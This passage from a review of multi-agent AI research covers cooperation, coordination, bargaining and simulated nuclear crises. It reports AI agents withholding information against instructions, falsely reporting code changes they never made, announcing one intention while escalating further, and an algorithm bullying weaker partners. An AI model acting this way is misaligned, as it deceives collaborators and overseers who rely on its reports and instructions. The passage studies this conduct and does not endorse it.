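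Yadav and colleagues' experiment is the best reply to these objections. The instructions stated a group goal, so withholding information was the wrong choice, and no textbook recommends withholding information that an agent can share without harming itself. OpenAI's o3 withheld information anyway. One weakness is that the agents could see a table of everyone's revenue, which might have made them competitive. Even if it did, an agent that disregards its instructions after seeing such a table is an unreliable partner.

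### What made the agents cooperate more

Different remedies worked for different failures. Piatti and colleagues improved the management of shared resources by prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the prompt stated the largest catch that would not reduce the following month's stock, so the agents did not have to do the hardest part of the calculation. The improvement is further evidence that many of them had failed because they lacked foresight. Discussion helped too, reducing overuse by 21%.

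These improvements were vulnerable to a selfish newcomer. When Piatti and colleagues added an agent that cared only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Yadav and colleagues added three explicit rules to the general instruction to cooperate: ask for what you need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks at once. GPT-5-mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83%. But o3's output rose because it submitted more of the tasks it was able to finish, not because it shared more. Even with the rule to send what others asked for, it answered only 57% of requests, compared with 60% without the rules. The small payment for sharing nearly tripled o3's output and increased the proportion of requests it answered to 69%.

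Hiding public messages, the other agents' revenues and each agent's own earlier notes raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Because all three were hidden at once, it isn't clear which mattered. The result does show that a remedy for an uncooperative model can make a cooperative one worse.

Liu and colleagues tested a more lasting remedy by retraining Mistral-7B, a small model, to imitate reasoning about the public goods game that looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 past rounds in view, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, although the training included neither game.

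Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final decision. But 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate, perhaps unconditionally, as well as to look ahead. Cooperation close to 100% is excellent between copies of the same model, but a less scrupulous partner could easily exploit an agent that always cooperates.

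## How well capable AI systems work together, and with people, on shared tasks

Partners who want the same outcome have no reason to cheat each other, but they can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems become more capable. If they are right, systems that are better at working alone should usually be better at working together too. Recent experiments have measured both abilities.

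### Two programmers or one

Programmers often divide up work, so software is a natural test of cooperation. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task involves adding two compatible features that usually require changes to overlapping code. In one condition, a single agent builds both features. In the other, two copies of the same model build one each, working on separate copies of the code and messaging each other whenever they like. A program then merges their work and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

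| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Pair's total as a share of the single agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 73% |

All five models did worse in pairs than alone. They rank in the same order in both columns, so models that programmed better alone also did better in pairs, but programming skill was a poor predictor of how much a model's performance fell. MiniMax-M2's performance fell far more than that of the weaker Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-30B's fell the least, mainly because it was already so low when the model worked alone.

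Some of the loss might come from splitting the job, since neither agent sees all of it. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The developers also solved far more than GPT-5 did alone, so they may simply have been better programmers. Pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature, which is more informative than the comparison with humans. A few of these failures may still have been ordinary coding errors, because a model that builds a feature once won't necessarily manage it again.

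Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported adding it, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code, so it had to rely on that report. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, such as when an agent asked which approach to use and its partner never answered.

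Nobody gained from these broken promises, whereas someone who breaks a promise in a prisoner's dilemma does. So the cause looks much more like an inability to keep promises than an unwillingness to.

GPT-5 pairs succeeded about 28% of the time whether or not they could message each other, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines. But two agents could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what values the code should use, so their work merged without conflicts and then failed the tests.

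Larger teams did worse still. In a small trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, part of the drop came from having more features to get right.

### Newer models and better-organised teams

The researchers' website later reported that one agent using GPT-5.5, a newer model, solved 56% of the tasks and two agents solved 51% (CooperBench, 2026). The gap had shrunk from about 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to about 5. But the newer agents could also fetch each other's code from a shared repository, whereas the earlier pairs could only exchange messages, so the newer model doesn't account for all of the improvement. The repository also caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of pairs, the agents copied each other's code until both had identical versions and one of the two features was lost.

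Two agents outperformed one once they had a clearer structure, in which one agent led and merged the work and both used a shared task list and notes. These teams solved 61% of the tasks. In a smaller test, removing the notes cut the team's successes from 31 out of 50 to 15 out of 46. The arrangement was slower because the lead agent typically worked for another two minutes after its partner finished. The team's advantage may depend on the software that runs the agents. With a different program, CooperBench (2026) measured an advantage of only 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

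Agents did better on closely linked tasks when they took turns. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) compared several arrangements on 14 such tasks. Agents working one after another, with an explicit agreement at the handover, solved eight. A single agent solved five, and agents that split the work and ran at the same time solved two. With so few tasks, these numbers are only suggestive.

Some teams of AI agents hardly need to coordinate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites work in which several agents answered the same short programming problems and then voted. Accuracy rose with the number of agents because the votes corrected individual errors. According to the same paper, it is not yet known when agents that have to coordinate do better than one strong model. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve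 users, the burden of proof lies with those who propose a team.

### Half a map each

A failed programming task has many possible causes. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task, in which two agents move through a small maze. Each agent sees only half of the squares, and both must agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both half-maps and worked alone. The score is the fraction of the shortest route that the agents completed. If the route has eight steps and a pair stops two steps from the goal, the pair scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

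Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, and almost all of them scored lower when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone. Some failures began with a small misunderstanding. For example, one copy of xAI's Grok-3 gave positions as row then column, but the other read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same either way, so the mistake wasn't immediately obvious.

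Larger models and reasoning models generally worked together better, as Hammond and colleagues would expect. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller GPT-4.1-mini could both solve the mazes alone, but o3 did much better than GPT-4.1-mini when working with a partner. It started by defining a coordinate system, giving its starting position and asking for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini explained what the symbols on its map meant but not how it would refer to positions. One exception was Grok-3, which did worse in pairs than the smaller Grok-3-mini.

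When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly imitated its vaguer way of communicating. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker agents, even though o3 had seen only half the maze. So a capable agent can make its partner more effective, but it may lose much of this advantage if it follows the partner's way of communicating.

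### Two equally good conventions

The agents in the mazes could discuss their misunderstandings, but in other situations partners have to interpret each other's actions without having agreed what those actions mean. People often rely on conventions to do this. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one possible solution. Driving on the left is an example, since driving on the right would work just as well.

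*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game of this kind. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. They share 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which uses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

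If Alice and Bob have trained together, they may have learned that "on" means cat. They then match every time and score 10. Another pair may have learned that "on" means dog, which works equally well. Suppose a newcomer who is equally likely to have learned either convention replaces Bob. He matches Alice half the time, so if he always follows his own convention, their average score is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

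Making both players more intelligent doesn't help them match conventions, because nothing in the game makes one convention better than the other. But a better reasoner might realise that the two players have no shared convention and remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points. If *q* is the probability that their conventions match, signalling is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) points on average, which is more than 5 only when *q* is greater than 3/4.

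Many leading models signalled anyway, although their instructions were to aim for good results with other models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog. Each described its choice as the usual or natural one. Hayler and colleagues also asked five models, including these two, to write programs to play the game. Many matched "on" with cat because "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched "off" with cat. Even the alphabetical rule would fail between an English speaker and a German speaker, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

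Greater capability did not reliably improve cooperation. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. The much smaller Qwen3-14B almost always removed the wall. With more reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist, but the newer Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

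The small model may have succeeded more through caution than insight. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals or translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B removed the wall less often, although the best move hadn't changed. GPT-5.2 also did badly when they told it that its partner was an identical copy. It almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so even a perfect copy could not have used the light to tell which animal it had seen.

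A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions largely solved the problem in this game, because agents given the instruction consistently removed the wall. But in games that gave agents time to develop a convention, the same instruction made them too cautious to do so.

### How agents develop private codes

Researchers knew about this problem before language models became common, because they often trained game-playing agents through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Suppose that early in training, Alice happens to turn the light on slightly more often for cats, and Bob happens to guess "cat" slightly more often when it is on. They score a little better when these habits coincide, so training strengthens both until they become a fixed rule. Training doesn't penalise a rule that outsiders can't understand, because the agent never plays with outsiders.

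Much of the research on private conventions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and try to play cards in the right order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of such a convention, in which a player says "blue" to tell its partner to play the first card from the left. A partner who didn't know the convention would take the hint to be about colour.

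In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a leading Hanabi agent scored an average of 23.99 out of 25 with copies of itself, but 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random starting point of their training. The lower score therefore came from differences in the agents' conventions rather than a lack of skill. The paper's method, other-play, trains an agent not to rely on arbitrary distinctions, such as which of several interchangeable colours a card has. In a preliminary test with people who knew the game but weren't experts, the other-play agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent.

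Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found a similar problem with human partners in Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen to make soup. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a program that imitated human play, they did much worse than agents designed to work with that program. The same gap appeared with real people, but it was smaller. The agents designed for human partners did better mainly because they adapted to what the other player was doing.

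Training with more varied partners can help AI agents work with people, but the partners' goals have to include the ones people have. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen. An agent trained on several different conventions scored higher with them than an expert human partner did on average, although the difference was only just statistically significant. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with many partners ignored a person's attempt to make tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners followed different conventions, but all of them were trying to make onion soup.

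A strong agent may also act as if its partner were equally skilled. In chess, a brilliant sacrifice can lose the game if a weaker player has to make the next move. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested this in chess variants where a strong program and a weaker one play on the same side. Conventional engines, designed to find near-perfect moves, were poor partners. Agents trained to allow for a weaker partner did better than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were programs too, so the study doesn't show how well the agents would work with people.

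### Working with people

People read more into a hint than its literal meaning, and they can do this with an AI partner if it chooses its hints well. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured this in recorded games of Hanabi. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail if the player knew only the literal meaning of the hints and the visible cards, then compared this with how often plays actually failed. Human pairs failed 26 percentage points less often than the calculation predicted, and people with AI partners failed 16 points less often.

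The choice of AI partner made a large difference in the human-AI games. Two of the three programs chose hints by considering what the person was likely to do next, while the third just gave informative hints. People's plays failed 34% of the time with the third program but only 14% with the best of the other two. Two participants made more than half of these plays, but the third program also did worse when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different partners.

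A high score may not be enough to make people like an AI partner, however. Fukushima and colleagues cite an earlier Hanabi study in which people preferred programs with hand-written rules to ones that had learned to play, although both scored about the same.

Recent language models can be good at deciding when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model and a person one piece each in a small maze, and the team won when either piece reached the target. Only one piece could move each turn, and the model, which saw the whole maze, decided who moved. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models solved nearly every maze, while the older Command R solved 22%.

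The three stronger models almost always moved their own piece first when it was at least as close to the target as the person's. When the person's piece was two steps closer, they gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. Command R often involved the person, but did so regardless of whose piece was closer. Judged only by how often it asked for help, Command R might have looked like the best teammate.

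The main measure was the model's choice before anyone had moved, so it matters less that the human players were four of the paper's authors. The study therefore shows that the stronger models recognised when a partner would be useful, but not how well they would deal with an unpredictable person.

### Whether capability itself does harm

In the programming tasks, more capable models did better both alone and in pairs. Larger models and reasoning models also tended to do better in the shared mazes, and the models that could solve mazes alone were better at deciding when to involve a person. Performance dropped when an agent got a partner, but each experiment measured that drop by comparing a model with itself, so it doesn't show that more capable models work less well with a partner than less capable ones.

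The cat-and-dog game is the best evidence that capability can harm cooperation, since some larger models and some models that reasoned for longer did worse. But other models improved with more reasoning, and the errors came from models assuming a convention that didn't exist. Developers had trained the chess engines and Hanabi agents to win alone or with copies of themselves, so these systems became good at that and not at working with other partners. Other training methods made agents better partners, so the harm came from the choice of training rather than from capability itself.

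Capability alone is still not enough for good teamwork, and a better solo score can hide how much is lost when agents work together. In the programming experiment, a single GPT-5 agent solved 132 more tasks than a pair did, while the difference for Qwen3-30B was only 11. GPT-5 pairs did much better overall than Qwen3-30B pairs, but solo scores overestimated their performance by far more.

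## Bargaining, threats and escalation between capable agents

Unlike partners on a shared task, rivals over a prize want different outcomes, and they can threaten each other. But a fight uses up resources the rivals could have divided, so two capable agents should have a strong reason to settle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with rational leaders still go to war. His analysis closely parallels economists' accounts of why people go to court instead of settling, and much of it applies to any two parties that can harm each other.

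### Why rational parties fight

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, each side loses 10, the winner takes the whole prize, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The range is 20 wide because a fight would destroy 20 in total.

Fearon showed that there is a range of deals both sides prefer to fighting whenever fighting wastes resources, the parties can divide the prize and neither likes to gamble. So it isn't enough to explain a war by saying that each side expected to gain from it, because both could have gained more from a deal.

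One explanation is that they disagree about who would win. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, it expects 70 from fighting and demands at least that much. If B believes A's chance is only 0.5, B expects 40 from fighting and offers A at most 60, so they cannot reach a deal. With these costs, this happens whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than 0.2.

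Better forecasting closes the gap between rivals' estimates of their chances in a conflict. Perfectly rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate, so they can disagree only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. But they may have good reasons to keep that information secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon points out that Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

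A party may also risk a fight deliberately. Suppose both sides agree that A's chance is 0.6, but A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30. A can safely demand 70. If it demands 90, B will accept only if its cost is 30, and otherwise they will fight, which is worth 50 to A. The larger demand is better for A if the probability *r* that B's cost is 30 satisfies

90*r* + 50(1 − *r*) > 70,

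which means when *r* is greater than 1/2. B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is 10, because it would make the same announcement if its cost were 30. It could prove its resolve by doing something that only a determined party would risk, such as mobilising troops, but that can itself start a war.

More information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Secrecy also poorly explains long wars, since after a few years the two sides usually know each other's strength well.

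### When one side is about to grow stronger

Now suppose A and B have no secrets and agree about everything. They divide a prize of 100 in each of four periods. The winner of a war gets all the remaining prizes, and each side still loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.9 from then on.

If B fights at once, it can expect 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150. If it waits, fighting in the second period will be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20, so A will need to give B no more than 20 over the last three periods. Even if A gives B the whole first prize, peace is worth at most 120 to B, so B fights.

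A expects 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 from this war. If A gave B 40 in every period instead, A would end with 240 and B with 160, and both would be better off. But B knows that once A is stronger, A will do better by cutting B's share. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it expects a later peace on bad terms, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

More intelligence would not help, because A and B have already reasoned correctly. What A lacks is a way to bind its future self. A slower change would help, however. Suppose A's chance rises to 0.9 in equal steps:

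| Period | A's chance of winning | Value to B of fighting now | What A gives B in this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 150 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At every point, B can expect as much from continued peace as it could get by fighting, so A can keep the peace by adding a very small amount to each payment. A ends up just as strong as before, but B never faces a sudden loss that A can't make up for in time. Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict, where large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even between fully informed parties.

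Fast and uneven growth in capability is therefore a cause of conflict by itself. If A and B became more capable at the same rate, A's chance would stay at 0.6 and they could keep sharing the prizes. The danger comes when one side pulls ahead quickly, as might happen if only one of two rival AI systems got a major upgrade. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to states racing to build AI systems far more capable than people, and argues that there is a significant risk that one state will attack before another succeeds.

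The rising side can sometimes reduce the danger by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. A developer might similarly give a rival access to its new model, though it would lose much of its advantage.

An advantage in striking first can also rule out a peaceful deal. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did. A would then need at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B would need at least 45, which adds up to more than 100. Repeated play doesn't help if the first strike eliminates the victim, because the victim can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause war by themselves. More often, they narrow the range of possible deals and make other problems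 harder to solve.

### Races to make commitments

If A's problem is that it cannot bind itself, agents that can make binding commitments should do better, but they can also use those commitments as threats, as a driver in the game of chicken does when she locks her steering wheel. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents able to make such commitments may rush to make them.

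According to this argument, an agent that chooses actions only for their expected consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, however unfair, when resisting would be worse, unless it is worried about its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms. An agent that stops to work out a reasonable commitment risks letting its rival commit first. So each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least about the other and about bargaining in general.

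Kokotajlo's main example is two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two well-known rules for dividing things fairly, and they can give very different splits. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 hours on a computer, and neither gets any unless they agree. A could use all 100 hours, but B could use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each party 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here that fraction is two thirds, so A gets about 67 hours and B about 33. If A insists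 on 67 hours and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117 hours, and neither gets any.

Both rules follow from principles that sound reasonable, so better reasoning would not necessarily lead A and B to the same one. Two agents could still fight even if both were intelligent, honest and unwilling to take more than a fair share.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early applies before an agent has become wise enough to foresee this problem and make a more sensible commitment. People rarely ruin themselves to carry out a threat, but he thinks AI systems might do so more often, because a change to an agent's code could bind it far more firmly than a resolution binds a person.

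This answer doesn't fit today's language models well, since their developers can retrain or replace them and the models can't promise that this won't happen. The argument also depends on agents giving in to whoever commits first. If an agent reliably ignores commitments designed to exploit it, nobody gains by making them. But the agent then needs a way to tell exploitation from a fair demand, which brings back the disagreement about fairness. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big and describes the post as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held".

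The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage. An agent that receives a demand it considers unfair can sometimes accept, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making the demand. In the example, if A demands 67 hours and B thinks 50 is fair, B could accept slightly less than three quarters of the time. A would then expect slightly less than 50 hours on average, so it would have no reason to demand more than 50. If A sincerely believes it deserves 67, the two will still reach a deal most of the time.

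### What verification and conditional commitments can solve

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, consider whether very capable AI systems would avoid wasteful conflict by themselves. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can do. One essay in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extends Fearon's list of causes of conflict to such systems. AGIs might fight because they have private information, can't commit to a peaceful settlement, or have made incompatible commitments.

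AI systems may have better remedies for the first two problems than states do. Japan in 1904 could not let Russian officers study its war plan, because they would have remembered it. An AI system could let a copy of its rival inspect its secrets, provided that the copy reported only the odds of victory. The two sides could then divide the prize according to those odds.

If agents can prove their strength without revealing anything harmful, they may not need such an arrangement. The strongest agents would prove their strength to get better terms. Any agent that stayed silent would then look weak, so the next strongest would have a reason to prove their strength, and so on down to the weakest.

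A binding agreement would solve the problem of shifting power. In the four-period example, A could commit to giving B 40 in each period as long as B kept the peace. Clifton suggests that two AI systems might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This is similar to programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. In theory, an efficient equilibrium always exists for agents that can disclose secrets conditionally and make conditional commitments.

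Getting to the point where AI systems can inspect each other reliably is difficult. A system needs time to make itself easy to inspect, and it might fall behind its rivals while it does so. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they reach that point. And a very complex system's willingness to fight may be too hard to summarise for a rival to learn it without running computationally demanding simulations.

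Partial progress could even make matters worse. Clifton notes that agents whose threats are more credible may make more of them. Even with better verification, agents can make incompatible commitments, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. A fallback can help. For example, two agents could commit in advance to another bargaining procedure if their first demands clash, but both would have to adopt compatible fallbacks.

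All of these remedies assume that the agents would rather not fight. Clifton warns that training could produce agents that care less about avoiding conflict, especially if it rewards them for beating opponents instead of for doing well. In the original example with a prize of 100, if A and B each care only about the gap between their own result and the other's, A will accept a deal only if it gets at least 60, and B only if A gets at most 60. The range of acceptable deals shrinks from 50 to 70 down to exactly 60, and neither side gains anything by choosing that deal over a fight. Training agents this way would remove their reason to settle without making them any less intelligent.

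### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models handle threats by having the models play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

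Payne's study used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute over territory, alliances or survival. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

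At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models chose full nuclear war less often than the last column suggests. They reached it three times, but only Gemini chose it, in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser attack and the accident rule raised it to the maximum.

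Even when losing, no model ever used any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

The models also misrepresented their intentions, as Fearon's theory would predict. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against other models. Its opponents had often learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier caution as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply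 and won.

The scenarios gave the models roles, some of them aggressive, so their choices do not establish that they favor war. In one game, Claude wrote, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." One of the leaders had a reputation for unpredictability, which Gemini readily played up. The games also had winners and losers and, as in the simpler social dilemmas, the models' choices harmed no real people.

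The deadlines are also hard to interpret. Payne built them into particular scenarios, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to other features of those scenarios. And because the comparison was between four games and eight, a few unusual games could have changed the result considerably.

The roles don't explain everything, however, because models with the same instructions can evidently behave very differently. In an alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, although one of them was slowly losing territory. An organisation that used a model as an adviser would also give it a role and a deadline, so the model's behaviour under those conditions matters even if it doesn't reveal a stable character.

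The study is much less informative about whether capability causes escalation. The three models came from different developers, and Payne did not compare weaker and stronger versions of any of them. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline suggests that a model can be either restrained or aggressive at the same level of capability. People did not play the same games, so it isn't clear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. A useful next test would be to reward both sides for avoiding war and check whether more capable models reach a peaceful deal more often.

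## Whether AI systems and people cooperate when their aims diverge

The models in Payne's crisis games faced only each other, but outside the laboratory people are usually involved, either as partners or as outsiders. A driver who meets someone else's self-driving car on a narrow road is its partner, and either can refuse to give way. A shopper is an outsider when two pricing programs cooperate to keep a price high, and she pays more the better they cooperate.

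### People who exploit cooperative machines

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 600 people in Japan and compares them with 604 people from an earlier experiment in the United States. Each person played one game once, for money, with either a human or an AI agent, and knew which.

One of the games was a trust game. The first player can end it immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for her partner. She already knows that her partner has cooperated, so she can't defend the selfish choice as a precaution. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma. These are the percentages that cooperated:

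| Game and country | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The AI agent's behavior doesn't explain the American results, because the researchers set it to cooperate exactly as often as people had in the same role. Americans also expected it to be about as cooperative as a person, but they felt less guilty about exploiting it. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited the agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

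The gap of 10 percentage points in the Japanese trust game was not statistically significant, but the experiment had too few second players to rule out a modest tendency to exploit machines. The difference between the two countries in that game is better established.

Karpus and colleagues are concerned about people exploiting machines that act for somebody else, such as a self-driving car with a passenger, even if cheating a program that has no use for money may seem harmless. Human drivers are already less likely to give way to such cars at junctions than to other drivers. Making the car more capable wouldn't necessarily help its passenger if people push in because they know it will yield.

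### Talking, bullying and keeping promises

A machine that meets the same person repeatedly can respond to bad treatment. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) first compared 25 algorithms in a wide range of repeated games. Methods similar to those behind champion poker programs did badly. Poker is a game of pure conflict, and skill at it evidently doesn't carry over to games in which both players can gain.

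The best algorithm, S++, chooses from a set of strategies using an aspiration level, the payoff it treats as achievable. It sets aside strategies expected to earn less than this, follows one of the others for a few rounds, and then moves its aspiration level towards what it just earned. Copies of S++ soon learned to cooperate with each other. When S++ played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people also often failed to cooperate.

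Crandall and colleagues then let players exchange nonbinding messages, known as cheap talk. The new version, S#, could send its plan to its partner and take the partner's proposals into account. In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

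Two copies of S# still did much better than either. Much of the failure in these games came from the people. Many abandoned a cooperative pattern that was working, which almost always reduced their own earnings, and many broke promises, while S# usually did neither. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been equally loyal and honest and had otherwise played the same way.

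In the game of chicken, however, S++ began by trying to bully a copy of itself and switched to fair strategies only when bullying failed. Bullying worked against a weaker learning program, so S++ kept doing it. An agent like this cooperates with partners who can resist it, which would do little to protect people if AI systems became much better than people at such games.

### Fair agents and generous ones

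The participants in Crandall's final study didn't know when they were playing with a machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) told their 1,152 participants when they were playing with an AI. People played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. The AI partners were language models assigned one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued their own interests, cooperative agents tried to help the person, and fair agents balanced both interests with a slight preference for their own.

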